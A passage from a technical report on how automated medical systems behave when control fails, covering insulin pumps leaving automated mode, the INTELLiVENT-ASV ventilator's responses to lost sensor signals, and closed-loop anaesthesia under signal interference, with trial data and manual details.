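| MiniMed 780G | 4,120 users | 0.9 | 94% |
| Omnipod 5 | Clinic patients | Not given | 99%, including 2% in the Limited state |
| Omnipod 5 | Newly diagnosed children and adolescents | Not given | 97% |
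| Control-IQ | Over 9,000 users | Not given | 94% |

The first Omnipod figure comes from *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* and the second from *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes Among Youth With New‐Onset Type 1 Diabetes*. Insulet's *Join Omnipod at the ADA 2026 Scientific Sessions* (2026) gives a lower median of 93.7%. Time in automated mode on this pump overstates how long the Pod responds to glucose, because it includes the Limited state, when the Pod does not. The Limited state accounted for 2% of the time, or about half an hour a day.

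These figures don't show that people no longer give up on automation. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, the source of the Control-IQ figure, included only people with twelve consecutive months of use, so it left out anyone who stopped sooner. Da Silva and colleagues, several of whom worked for Medtronic, also had no information on people who had stopped. The one-year 670G study did count these people, and an analysis like the Control-IQ one would have left out a third of its participants.

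### What an hour without automation costs

Comparing a user's glucose in automated and manual modes from pump records gives a biased estimate of how leaving automated mode affects glucose, because exits don't happen at random. On the 670G, many manual periods began because glucose had been above 250 mg/dL for three hours.

Suppose a user's pump switches to manual mode when glucose is at 290 mg/dL. Even if the user then doses perfectly and glucose falls by 40 mg/dL an hour, it will take 2 hours and 45 minutes to get back to 180. All of that time counts as high glucose in manual mode, although the high began in automated mode. If the pump left automated mode because the sensor failed, there may be no glucose readings for the manual period.

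Comparisons between users have a similar problem, because poor glucose control can cause low use of automated mode as well as result from it. At every visit in the one-year 670G study, use of automated mode correlated with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Automation probably explains part of that correlation, but people whose glucose is hard to control also get more forced exits and more alarms, and have more reason to stop using automated mode.

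A randomised trial avoids both problems. In *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Beck and Raghinaru (2020) studied 109 people aged 14 to 72 who had already used Control-IQ for six months. They randomly assigned 54 to keep using it and 55 to switch to Basal-IQ, which suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose but never raises the dose. Both groups kept the same model of pump and sensor, and everyone completed the 13-week trial.

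| | Kept Control-IQ | Switched to Basal-IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range before ever using Control-IQ | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Last 13 weeks on Control-IQ before the trial | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| 13 weeks of the trial | 67.6% | 60.4% |

The people who switched lost 9.6 percentage points of time in range, or about 2.3 hours a day, which erased all they had gained from automation. Adjusted for starting values, the difference between the groups was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.3). HbA1c was 7.5% in the group that switched and 7.2% in the other. The switchers' time above 250 mg/dL rose from 8.2% to 12.8%, about an hour more each day.

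Time in range also fell somewhat in the group that kept Control-IQ, partly because a software problem led the study to suspend the controller for about four weeks, affecting 50 of the group's 54 participants. Excluding those weeks, the group's time in range was 69.1% and the adjusted difference between the groups rose to 7.5 percentage points. The averages with and without those weeks imply that time in range was roughly 64% during the suspension, which suggests, as the planned comparison did, that time in range is lower without the controller.

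Even outside the suspension, Control-IQ was active only 88% of the time, mainly because the sensor and pump lost their connection. Scaling the 7.5 points up to full-time use gives about 8.5 points, or five more minutes in range for each hour of automation. At that rate, the adults in Ozer and colleagues' trial, who spent about 31% of the day in manual mode, would have lost nearly 40 minutes in range a day. A 780G user who spends 6% of the day outside automated mode would lose about 7 minutes. These estimates are crude because they apply a three-month result from one system to exits of a few hours on others, and exits tend to come at bad moments.

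Low glucose was about equally rare in both groups. It could be more common in ordinary manual mode, where the pump runs at a preset rate and does not stop insulin ahead of predicted lows, as Basal-IQ did.

Neither group had any severe low glucose or diabetic ketoacidosis. All three reported episodes of high glucose with ketones occurred in the group that switched, but two followed infusion-set failures and one followed a kidney stone. No controller can deliver insulin through a failed set, and three cases are too few to attribute to the loss of Control-IQ.

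### Preset rates that have gone out of date

The trial probably understates the loss for someone whose preset rate is wrong, because staff helped participants keep theirs accurate. During the earlier six-month trial, staff optimised participants' rates at the start and again at 2 and 13 weeks (O'Malley, Messer and colleagues, 2021). Brown and colleagues also phoned participants one and two weeks after they switched, reviewed their data and changed their settings where necessary.

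The CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 controllers don't normally use the preset insulin rate, so users may not notice when growth, a new job or a change in weight makes it wrong. People traditionally check the rate by fasting for 6 to 12 hours to see whether glucose stays level, and repeating the test at different times of day. This doesn't work in automated mode because the controller adjusts insulin delivery whenever glucose starts to drift.

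Preset background rates are often imprecise even when people use them daily. In *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025), Gasca Garcia, Thabit and colleagues analysed about 45 days of data from each of 12 adults on older pumps without full automation. Their software removed the glucose peaks that looked like meals and calculated how much glucose typically rose or fell in each remaining hour of the day. The change would be zero if the background rate were perfect.

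The hourly change in glucose was not zero in 286 of 288 values (99%), and Gasca Garcia and colleagues conclude that current methods of setting background insulin rates are inadequate. The 99% figure is much less alarming than it sounds, because even a drift of 1 mg/dL counts as an error. The changes totalled about 200 mg/dL over a day, or about 8 mg/dL an hour, although the largest hourly rise was about 46 mg/dL. Glucose also changes for reasons other than the background rate, including exercise and meals that the software missed.

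These adults' pumps ran on preset rates without an automated controller, so the study can't show how inaccurate preset rates become during months of automation. It does show that a rate can be somewhat wrong even while the user depends on it, and rates seem unlikely to become more accurate while they are not in use.

Sometimes a user needs the preset rate because the controller is still dosing for an earlier routine. Hjortdahl, Årsand and Joakimsen (2026) interviewed five physically active 780G users in Norway for *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*. One had moved from a long inactive period into a more physical job. The pump kept dosing as if the user were still inactive, and their glucose went low at least three or four times a day.

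When participants with this problem asked the health service for help, staff advised them to use manual mode until the pump had adapted, which was hard for people used to automation. Manual mode might not have solved the problem either, because a preset rate chosen during the inactive period would also have been too high for the new job until someone lowered it.

Other participants chose to switch to manual mode because they found the controller too slow during exercise, or because it handled rest days and sick days badly. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but their accounts suggest that some user-initiated exits on the 780G are deliberate attempts to get better control.

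Insulin needs change so much during pregnancy that clinicians still adjust the Omnipod 5's preset rates throughout, according to the review *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*. Needs then drop at birth, so a rate that was right the week before can be dangerously high the day after. Two Omnipod 5 users had their pumps returned to pre-pregnancy settings before delivery, and neither had low glucose afterwards.

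### Should prolonged high glucose end automated mode?

Glucose readings that stay high despite hours of heavy dosing may result from a faulty sensor or infusion set, a meal eaten without insulin, or illness. Insulet's user guide for the Omnipod 5 warns that falsely high readings can lead to severe low glucose, seizures and death.

A forced exit is a reasonable response to a false reading, because it stops the controller from adding more insulin in error. If the infusion set has failed, the exit changes nothing by itself, but it may prompt the user to find the fault. If the glucose really is high and the infusion set is working, the exit stops the extra insulin when the user most needs it.

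The case for forced exits therefore depends on how often each explanation is right. Children in the iLet's main trial averaged about one infusion set failure every seven or eight weeks. The children in Petrovski and colleagues' study still had 1.2 high-glucose exits a week in their third month. If their sets failed at the same rate, they would have had about nine high-glucose exits for every failed set. This ratio is rough, because the two groups used different pumps and it leaves out sensor errors. Still, it suggests that most high-glucose exits turned off automation for children whose infusion sets were working.

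A pump can stay in automated mode while the user checks for a fault, and both Medtronic and Insulet have moved towards this design. Medtronic's 780G no longer leaves automated mode because of high glucose, and its main trial recorded no diabetic ketoacidosis in more than 20,000 days of use. That is reassuring, but it is only about 55 person-years, so the true rate could still be as high as 5 cases per 100 users a year.

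The Omnipod 5's Automated Delivery Restriction alarm used to send users to manual mode after hours at the maximum dose. Insulet later replaced it with an alarm called Check Blood Glucose, which keeps the user in automated mode while the pump continues to make automatic corrections for high glucose. The FDA cleared the change on 3 December 2025 (FDA, 2025), and Fierce Biotech reported the US launch in June 2026, with other countries to follow later that year.

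In Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates*, Insulet's chief operating officer said the update answered users' two most frequent requests: the change to how the pump leaves automated mode and a lower glucose target of 100 mg/dL. There is little evidence yet on how the new alarm affects users' health. The clearance summary cites software testing and a simulated trial of the new target, but lists no clinical study of the change to leaving automated mode.

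Insulet's *Enhanced Omnipod 5 Algorithm, Improved Outcomes, and What's Next* (2026) promotes early real-world gains in time in range. The lower glucose target could produce such gains by itself. Insulet's chief medical officer told a 2026 conference that lowering the target from 120 to 100 mg/dL had raised time in range by 4.8% and insulin delivery by 12%, according to the trade publication Close Concerns. Because the same update lowered the target and removed the exit from automated mode, comparing users before and after it can't show whether removing the exit helped. A fair test would compare two groups with the same target but different alarms, measuring severe lows, ketones and the time taken to replace a failed infusion set.

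Removing the exit probably helps most users, because missed meal doses are much more common than badly wrong sensor readings. The main danger is that a user clears the new alarm without doing a fingerstick, and the pump keeps giving large doses in response to a false reading. The old exit also offered limited protection against this, since a user could return to automated mode after five minutes with the same faulty sensor.

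## What does a ventilator do when its automatic control fails?

A ventilator that loses automatic control normally keeps delivering breaths. If INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode that adjusts almost every setting by itself, loses the blood oxygen or carbon dioxide signal for 30 seconds, it freezes the settings that depend on that signal and sounds an alarm for staff to take over. Failure of the ventilator itself is far more dangerous, because someone then has to push air into the patient's lungs by hand, sometimes within a minute. In trials, patients did about as well with careful manual adjustment as with INTELLiVENT-ASV, so a few hours on frozen settings probably do a stable patient little harm.

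### How the layers fit together

INTELLiVENT-ASV runs on intensive care ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. It is for adults and children with a breathing tube and a predicted body weight of at least 7 kg. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) describes an outer layer of two controllers, which set targets, and an inner layer called Adaptive Support Ventilation (ASV), which turns one of those targets into breaths. The blower, valves and sensors are beneath both layers.

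The oxygenation controller reads SpO2 and sets FiO2 and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. The ventilation controller sets the minute volume, the amount of gas the patient breathes in a minute. If the patient makes no effort to breathe, it uses end-tidal CO2, the carbon dioxide measured at the end of each breath out. If the patient is breathing, it uses their breathing rate, with carbon dioxide only as a safety check.

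ASV then divides the minute volume into breaths. Seven litres a minute could be 14 breaths of 500 ml or 28 breaths of 250 ml. ASV calculates the combination that should take the patient the least effort, within limits that protect the lungs. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual HAMILTON-C6* (2022) gives the formula for one of these limits, the fastest rate at which the machine may breathe for the patient:

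Highest rate (breaths a minute) = 20 ÷ expiratory time constant (seconds)

The expiratory time constant measures how quickly the lungs empty. *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV) in ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2013) reports a median of 0.58 seconds in passive patients with normal lungs and 1.22 seconds in those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. The limit on breathing rate would be about 34 breaths a minute for the first group and 16 for the second. At a faster rate, the next breath could start before the last one had left the lungs.

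ASV gets this number from a flow sensor near the patient's mouth. It doesn't need the SpO2 or CO2 sensor, so losing either one stops only part of the outer layer. The ventilator then behaves as it would in plain ASV, a mode many patients use anyway, in which staff set the minute volume, FiO2 and PEEP.

### When a signal disappears

If the CO2 signal is missing or poor for more than 30 seconds, the ventilation controller stops adjusting minute volume. ASV keeps delivering the last setting, which Hamilton expresses as a percentage of normal minute volume. If that setting was below 100%, the ventilator raises it to 100%.

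Normal ventilation for a 70 kg adult is 7 litres a minute. If the sensor failed, a patient on 150% of that would stay on 10.5 litres a minute, while a patient on 70% would go from 4.9 to 7 litres a minute, an increase of 43%.

This rule combines two of the fallbacks from the start of the report, holding the last setting and moving to a cautious limit. More ventilation is usually the cautious choice, because too little lets carbon dioxide build up and makes the blood acidic. But low carbon dioxide narrows the brain's arteries, so extra ventilation can reduce blood flow to an injured brain. The rule may also interrupt weaning, the gradual withdrawal of the ventilator. INTELLiVENT-ASV's weaning function lowers the minute volume to 70% so that patients do more of the breathing themselves, and at 100% they have less need to.

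When the ventilator holds minute volume constant, carbon dioxide in the blood eventually settles at a level proportional to the amount the body produces divided by the ventilation that reaches working parts of the lung. If a fever raised production by 20%, a patient's level would rise gradually from 40 mmHg to about 48. Most patients would tolerate that until someone noticed.

If the ventilator loses the SpO2 signal for more than 30 seconds, it holds FiO2 and PEEP at their current values. This also disables a safety feature that raises oxygen when SpO2 falls. Normally, the ventilator switches to 100% oxygen immediately if SpO2 is dangerously low, and in less urgent cases it can raise FiO2 by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds. A patient on 40% oxygen could reach about 59% within two minutes. Without the signal, the ventilator does neither, so a patient whose lungs get worse stays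 on 40% until somebody intervenes.

The freeze can also leave a patient on too much oxygen. If the signal failed just after an emergency increase, the patient would presumably stay on 100% oxygen. Even with a good signal, the controller lowers FiO2 by only 5% of its current value each minute, so it would need about 18 minutes to return from 100% to 40%.

The two outer controllers can fail separately, so the ventilator can still control minute volume automatically if it loses the SpO2 signal, and oxygen if it loses the CO2 signal. The ventilator also has its own oxygen sensor, which checks the gas it delivers. According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2021), written for a different model, disabling that sensor ends automatic control of FiO2, but PEEP can stay automatic.

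Losing the flow sensor is more serious than a frozen outer controller because ASV needs the sensor to shape each breath. Hamilton Medical's ventilators have a separate Sensor Failure mode for this, and its alarm is high priority, whereas the alarms for a frozen outer controller are medium priority. Recalibrating the sensor also pauses automatic changes to FiO2 and PEEP.

| What the ventilator loses | What stops | What the patient receives | Alarm priority | What staff should do |
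|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 signal, for over 30 seconds | Automatic minute volume | Last minute volume, or 100% of normal if that is higher; FiO2 and PEEP still automatic | Medium | Check the patient and CO2 connections; set minute volume by hand |
| SpO2 signal, for over 30 seconds | Automatic FiO2 and PEEP; emergency switch to 100% oxygen | Last FiO2 and PEEP; minute volume still automatic | Medium | Check the patient and oximeter; set FiO2 and PEEP by hand |
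| Flow sensor | Automatic minute volume and ASV's own adjustments | Breaths in Sensor Failure mode | High | Check the tubing; recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| Oxygen supply | Automatic FiO2 and PEEP | Possibly less oxygen than the setting | High | Check the patient and supply; ventilate another way until the supply is working |

Automatic control resumes by itself when a good CO2 or SpO2 signal returns. But the instructions for both alarms include switching the frozen settings to manual, and a clinician who does this must later switch them back. A nurse who quickly switches to manual because of a loose sensor could therefore leave the patient without automatic control for longer than if the nurse had only reattached the sensor.

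After a flow sensor failure or a disconnected tube, how soon automatic adjustment resumes depends on how long the problem lasted. If staff fix it within five minutes, adaptive support ventilation (ASV) waits four breaths before adjusting anything, and the ventilation controller waits ten breaths, or about 40 seconds at 15 breaths a minute. After a longer interruption, the ventilation controller waits two minutes, and ASV restarts from its initial settings because its measurements of the patient's lungs may no longer be accurate.

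The screen shows a rotating blue circle for automatic control, a solid red one for a frozen controller and a grey one for manual control. Routine tasks such as suctioning mucus from the breathing tube pause the outer controllers, but in some cases the blue circle keeps rotating, so staff could think these controllers are still adjusting treatment.

### Signals that look good but mislead

End-tidal CO2 is normally 2 to 5 mmHg below the level in arterial blood, but the gap can widen if blood flows past parts of the lung that receive no air, or if air reaches parts with little blood flow. Even an accurate reading of the patient's breath is then a misleading guide to the CO2 level in their blood.

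In two of the 100 patients in Arnal and colleagues' study, the gap between CO2 levels in the breath and blood grew and severe acidosis developed, so staff switched off the ventilation controller for a day. No sensor had failed, so the 30-second rule would not have helped. Hamilton Medical therefore requires monitoring that doesn't depend on the ventilator, such as blood tests, and lets staff shift the CO2 target to allow for a wider gap.

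The ventilator can also reject a correct reading. It treats an end-tidal CO2 below 10 mmHg as unreliable, and usually it is, because the sensor is dirty or the tube has come off. But when the heart stops pumping effectively, little carbon dioxide reaches the lungs, so a cardiac arrest can look like a faulty sensor. The manual says not to use the ventilation controller in cardiac arrest.

Sometimes the controller itself becomes unstable. If PEEP or minute volume swings widely in a short time, the ventilator raises a high-priority alarm, and staff should check the patient and set the affected control to manual. Instability is a general risk of feedback control, because a late correction can overshoot and lead to another in the opposite direction.

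When a controller reaches its limit, which for minute volume is 200% of normal, the ventilator keeps delivering the maximum and raises a low-priority alarm. Early automated insulin pumps instead left automated mode after hours at the maximum dose. Continuing makes more sense for a ventilator, since a patient who needs 200% would be in immediate trouble on much less.

### When the patient stops breathing

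Many patients on ventilators start their own breaths. In pressure support, a common assisted mode, the ventilator adds pressure to each breath the patient starts but starts none itself. If the patient stops breathing, perhaps because of a sedative or exhaustion, the ventilator stops delivering breaths too.

If a patient in an assisted mode stops breathing, the ventilator switches to apnoea backup. It times the gap since the last breath, and when the gap exceeds a set limit, commonly about 20 seconds, it starts delivering breaths at a rate and size that staff have chosen. It typically returns to the assisted mode once the patient starts breathing again.

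Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual HAMILTON-T1* (2024), for a transport ventilator, groups apnoea backup with the treatment settings that staff review before ventilation starts, rather than with the responses to faults. The backup therefore depends on how well those settings suit the patient, and, as with an insulin pump's preset basal rate, nobody may notice if they no longer do.

INTELLiVENT-ASV depends less on a separate backup because, when a patient stops breathing, ASV itself delivers machine breaths, aiming for the same minute volume. After five machine breaths in a row, which take 20 seconds at 15 breaths a minute, the ventilation controller treats the patient as passive and goes back to regulating carbon dioxide.

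This still works if the CO2 sensor has failed. The 70 kg patient in the earlier example would be on at least 7 litres a minute, and ASV would deliver all of it. The rule that raises minute volume to 100% helps here because 70% might be enough for someone who is still breathing but too little for someone who has stopped.

The ventilator also checks for implausibly fast breathing. In patients over 40 kg, the ventilation controller freezes if the measured rate stays above 60 breaths a minute for 30 seconds (100 in smaller patients). Very few adults could breathe that fast for long, so the more likely cause is false triggering, in which the ventilator registers a leak or water moving in the tube as a breath. Without the freeze, the controller would increase the minute volume, because it normally responds to fast breathing by giving the patient more help.

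### When the ventilator itself fails

All the fallbacks so far need a working ventilator. If a technical fault affects the machine itself, the HAMILTON-C6 switches to what Hamilton Medical calls safety ventilation. Hamilton's *Addendum for HAMILTON-C6 Operator's Manual* (2026) says this mode changes how the ventilator operates to preserve its essential function, and warns that staff also have to do some things by hand. If the machine can't provide safety ventilation, it enters what Hamilton calls the ambient state, in which valves open and connect the patient to room air.

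The open valves matter because the patient's only airway is a tube sealed into the windpipe. If the valves stayed shut, even a patient strong enough to breathe couldn't get any air. But an open valve doesn't move air, so a paralysed or deeply sedated patient still gets none.

High pressure can also open the valve. iFixit's *Medical Equipment*, a repair guide, says that the HAMILTON-C3 is designed to keep airway pressure below 60 cmH2O and opens its ambient valve at 75 cmH2O. This protects the lungs from bursting, but the patient then needs another source of breaths.

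If the C6 ventilator's screen fails or loses its connection to the rest of the machine, the display may go dark while the ventilator keeps working normally. Staff should check the small lung-shaped light on the front. If it flashes green, ventilation continues and they have time to arrange a replacement. If it is dark, the ventilator has stopped or entered the ambient state, and they must ventilate the patient another way immediately.

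A buzzer also sounds, but with some faults it starts only after 30 seconds. That could be too late for the sickest patients, whose oxygen saturation can collapse within seconds.

The usual replacement is a self-inflating bag, which a person squeezes to push air through the breathing tube. It refills by itself and needs neither electricity nor compressed gas. A Medtronic ventilator manual reproduced by ManualMachine says that an alternative should always be available while the ventilator is in use, and warns that patients can die if staff can't reach one immediately.

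A hand-squeezed bag can replace a ventilator's breaths, but it needs attachments to maintain PEEP and supply extra oxygen. In Arnal and colleagues' study, the passive patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs, had a median PEEP of 11 cmH2O and a median FiO2 of 35%. A plain bag with no oxygen supply would give them no PEEP and 21% oxygen. Without PEEP, parts of an inflamed lung can collapse within a few breaths, so these patients need a bag with a PEEP valve and an oxygen line. Each patient also needs one person squeezing the bag full-time, so a fault that stopped many ventilators at once would quickly occupy all of a unit's staff.

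### Oxygen control for preterm infants

Preterm infants are too small for INTELLiVENT-ASV, but some neonatal ventilators have controllers that adjust only FiO2. The infants' FiO2 needs very frequent adjustment because their breathing is irregular and their SpO2 can fall sharply many times a day.

Both too much and too little oxygen can harm preterm infants. Excess oxygen disturbs the growth of blood vessels in the retina and can lead to blindness. Too little raises the risk of death and of severe bowel disease. Large trials compared SpO2 targets of 85–89% with 91–95%, and together they found more deaths in the lower range and more treatment for eye disease in the higher one. The safe band is therefore only a few percentage points wide, and when the SpO2 signal fails, no FiO2 is clearly the cautious choice.

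Excess oxygen is also hard to detect. Once SpO2 approaches 100%, haemoglobin can carry hardly any more oxygen, so the reading barely changes even if the amount dissolved in the blood doubles. The only sign that an infant has been left on a high FiO2 may be a reading of 99%.

The controller that Langanky and colleagues studied fell back to the infant's recent average FiO2. Suppose an infant has averaged 30% oxygen and the controller has raised FiO2 to 50% because SpO2 is falling. If the signal then fails, FiO2 drops to roughly 31%.

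INTELLiVENT-ASV would hold the oxygen at 50%. This works well for brief gaps like those in Langanky and colleagues' study, which lasted a median of 51 seconds, but not if the sensor has fallen off the infant's foot and nobody replaces it for ten minutes. The infant may recover in the first minute and then spend nine more on oxygen it no longer needs.

A time limit could reduce both risks. The ventilator could hold the raised FiO2 for one minute, then move gradually towards the recent average. The hold would last through slightly more than half of those gaps, and the gradual return would limit the oxygen dose if the sensor stayed off. Temporary insulin rates in Loop and OpenAPS similarly expire after 30 minutes, but the limit here has to be far shorter because a preterm infant's needs change much faster. The best length would need testing, because a longer hold protects more infants from low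 oxygen but exposes others to too much.

### How often staff had to take over

Arnal and colleagues used INTELLiVENT-ASV on 100 patients in a French intensive care unit in 2010 and 2011, from soon after the start of ventilation until the breathing tube came out or the patient died. Over 392 patient-days they recorded no safety problems and never had a medical reason to switch to another mode. Both outer controllers were active 95% of the time, only the ventilation controller 4% of the time, and only the oxygenation controller 1% of the time.

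Poor SpO2 readings were the most common reason for switching off automatic control. Staff turned off the FiO2 and PEEP controllers for a day in seven patients, of whom five were in shock, one had been cooled as a treatment and one had severe arterial disease. All three reduce blood flow to the skin, where the sensor takes its reading. Patients in shock are also among those whose oxygen needs can change fastest, so they tend to lose automatic control when it would be most useful.

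Staff also took manual control of PEEP in three patients for clinical reasons, such as a collapsed lung, and of FiO2 in one patient who was getting too much oxygen.

The study recorded no safety events among its 100 patients, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. It had no comparison group, and one author worked for Hamilton. The study counted only the times staff had to stop a controller and set the ventilator by hand. A controller would have frozen if a signal vanished for two minutes and returned, but this would not have been counted, so short freezes may be much more common than the results suggest.

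Three small randomised studies counted manual adjustments. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* followed 24 patients with ARDS for 48 hours. *In neuro critical care, capnia can be optimally controlled* tested each method for two hours in 11 patients with brain injuries or bleeding. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) tested each method for three hours in 53 patients and counted only changes to FiO2 and PEEP.

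| Study | Period | Manual adjustments per patient, INTELLiVENT-ASV | Manual adjustments per patient, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARDS patients | 48 hours | 2 (median) | 17 (median) |
| Brain-injured patients | 2 hours | 0.2 (average) | 2 (average) |
| Botta and colleagues, FiO2 and PEEP only | 3 hours | 0 (median); 1.3 (average) | 2 (median); 2.1 (average) |

The conventional column gives a rough idea of the work staff take on when a controller freezes. For a patient with ARDS, 17 adjustments in 48 hours is about one every three hours. The brain-injured patients needed one an hour, probably because staff were trying to keep carbon dioxide within a narrow range. Staff can manage either rate for a single patient.

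In Botta and colleagues' study, the automatic controller changed FiO2 or PEEP a median of 32 times in three hours, far more often than the staff did. Oxygenation was no better, with an average of 45.9% of breaths falling in the best zone for SpO2, FiO2 and PEEP under either method. Most of the controller's changes were apparently unnecessary, at least for stable patients over a few hours, which is good evidence that briefly freezing the settings does little harm.

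In the ARDS study, which was longer and in sicker patients, SpO2 was in the best range for a median of 78% of the time with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 44% with conventional ventilation. The study had only 24 patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that a freeze would matter more for someone whose lungs are changing from hour to hour.

Automation also produced more alarms. Botta and colleagues counted an average of 6.9 oxygen-related alarms per patient in three hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 1.4 with conventional ventilation. The alarms lasted 6.6 minutes in total, compared with 2.2. The averages work out at about seven extra alarms for each manual adjustment saved. Some of these alarms, such as the one for a frozen oxygenation controller, don't exist in conventional modes. The staff were experienced with INTELLiVENT-ASV, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the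 difference.

### The ACTiVE trial

The largest test of INTELLiVENT-ASV is the ACTiVE trial, which ran in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units from 2020 to 2025. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports results for 1,201 adults randomly assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a strict protocol. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator, with death counting as zero.

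| | INTELLiVENT-ASV | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning patients face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The difference in the main outcome could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06), and so could the differences in deaths and time on the ventilator. Severe low oxygen and rescue treatment were less common with INTELLiVENT-ASV, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

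Ventilation quality was better with automatic control. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of the trial for intensive care doctors, notes that this result comes from only the 13% of patients with enough detailed data. Among them, 26.9% of the automatic group and 45.0% of the conventional group spent time in a zone the researchers had defined as critical. So conventional ventilation probably exposed patients to poor settings more often, but this had no measurable effect on survival or how soon they came off the ventilator.

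The conventional group is the best case for a patient whose controller has just failed. Its staff followed a protocol for lung-protective settings and assessed patients at least three times a day for readiness to breathe with less help. They also knew from the start that they would set the ventilator themselves. A patient whose controller freezes at night gets the same quality of care only if somebody answers the alarm and then keeps checking.

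The trial also excluded some of the patients most likely to need a fallback, those whose pulse oximetry was unreliable, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning or sickle cell disease. Patients assigned to INTELLiVENT-ASV spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in that mode, but this figure doesn't show how often the sensors failed, because a ventilator stays in the mode when its controller freezes.

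## What does closed-loop anaesthesia do when a sensor or controller fails?

A closed-loop anaesthesia system that loses its sensor signal normally keeps giving the drug. Intravenous systems hold the estimated drug concentration steady or raise it. GE Healthcare's gas machine either increases its gas flow or returns control of the settings to the anaesthetist. Stopping the drug would usually be worse, because a patient could start to wake within ten minutes while still paralysed. An anaesthetist is in the room throughout. In trials, clinicians abandoned automatic control in roughly 2 to 7% of operations.

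### Two kinds of system

Intravenous systems control a pump that infuses propofol. Operating theatres have no routine way to measure propofol in the blood, so the software estimates its concentration with a mathematical model of the body. The software measures the drug's effect with a depth-of-anaesthesia index, most often the bispectral index (BIS). BIS runs from about 100 in an awake person to 0 when the brain shows no electrical activity, and the usual target is 40 to 60.

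Gas systems measure the drug itself in each exhaled breath. The patient breathes through a circuit that removes carbon dioxide and recycles the remaining gas, while the machine adds fresh gas, a mixture of oxygen, air or nitrous oxide, and anaesthetic vapour. With GE Healthcare's Et Control software, the anaesthetist sets targets for exhaled oxygen and anaesthetic, and the machine adjusts the fresh gas to reach them.

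Gas control is the more established of the two. Hospitals outside the United States have used Et Control since 2010, and the FDA approved it in March 2022, for adults only (FDA, *Et Control*). GE was then selling it in 101 countries, according to the FDA safety summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Et Control*. A 2014 briefing from NICE, which advises England's health service, lists three machines from other makers that appear to do a similar job (*End-tidal Control software for use with Aisys closed circuit anaesthesia systems*).

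Nihon Kohden has sold a system called AsisTIVA in Japan since July 2023, according to AMED, the Japanese agency that funded its development. It automatically controls propofol, the painkiller remifentanil and the muscle relaxant rocuronium. The Japanese device regulator, PMDA, describes it as software for use under an anaesthetist's supervision. Most other propofol controllers, including the Canadian and Belgian ones below, are research systems.

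### When an electric scalpel drowns the signal

Surgeons cut tissue and seal blood vessels with electric current, which can swamp the much weaker brain signal at the electrodes on the patient's forehead. van Heusden, West and colleagues describe a typical case from their Vancouver trial in *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*. An electric surgical tool interrupted the reading of anaesthetic depth 14 minutes into the case, and at 27 minutes the propofol syringe ran empty, which stopped the infusion. The operation went normally, and the researchers expect temporary failures like these in most operations.

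The software first has to detect that a reading is bad. Depth monitors provide a signal quality score from 0 to 100, and clinicians treat readings with a score of 50 or less as unreliable. A bad reading may still look plausible. *Kalman filter soft sensor to handle signal quality loss* (Wahlquist, Paolino and colleagues, 2025) models interference as a delay, so that at a score of 50 the displayed reading is a minute old. A controller that acts on it could keep adding propofol after the patient is already deep enough.

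The next step is to wait, since many disturbances are short. The Chinese system in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* collects a BIS value every five seconds but acts on a three-minute average of 36 readings. Suppose interference pushes the reading from 50 to 90. If it lasts 15 seconds, the average rises by 40 × 3 ÷ 36, or about 3 points, and stays within the system's target band of 45 to 55. If it lasts 30 seconds, the average rises by about 7 points and the controller responds even though the patient hasn't changed. Longer averaging would prevent that, but the controller would also take longer to respond to a patient who really was waking.

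If the signal stays bad, the system has to set the dose without it. The intensive care system that Neckebroek and colleagues tested in Ghent holds the last target concentration. This is safer than holding the last infusion rate, which would let the estimated concentration climb as the patient's tissues fill with propofol. With the target held, the pump continues to follow the model and slows the infusion to keep the estimated concentration level.

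AsisTIVA raises its target concentration over time while the signal is poor. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) describes this as one of several safety features added for urgent situations. The target also has a floor of 1.4 µg/ml for patients under 80 and 1.0 µg/ml for older ones. These rules favour too much anaesthetic over too little, which suits a paralysed patient with a healthy heart better than a frail one whose blood pressure is already low. One patient in the trial spent long periods too deeply anaesthetised because the floor stopped the controller from reducing propofol further.

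Wahlquist and colleagues propose a gradual change instead of a switch. Their software combines the monitor's reading with the model's prediction and gives the reading less weight as its quality falls. It does this by assuming a larger measurement error:

Assumed error = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (1 − quality score ÷ 100)

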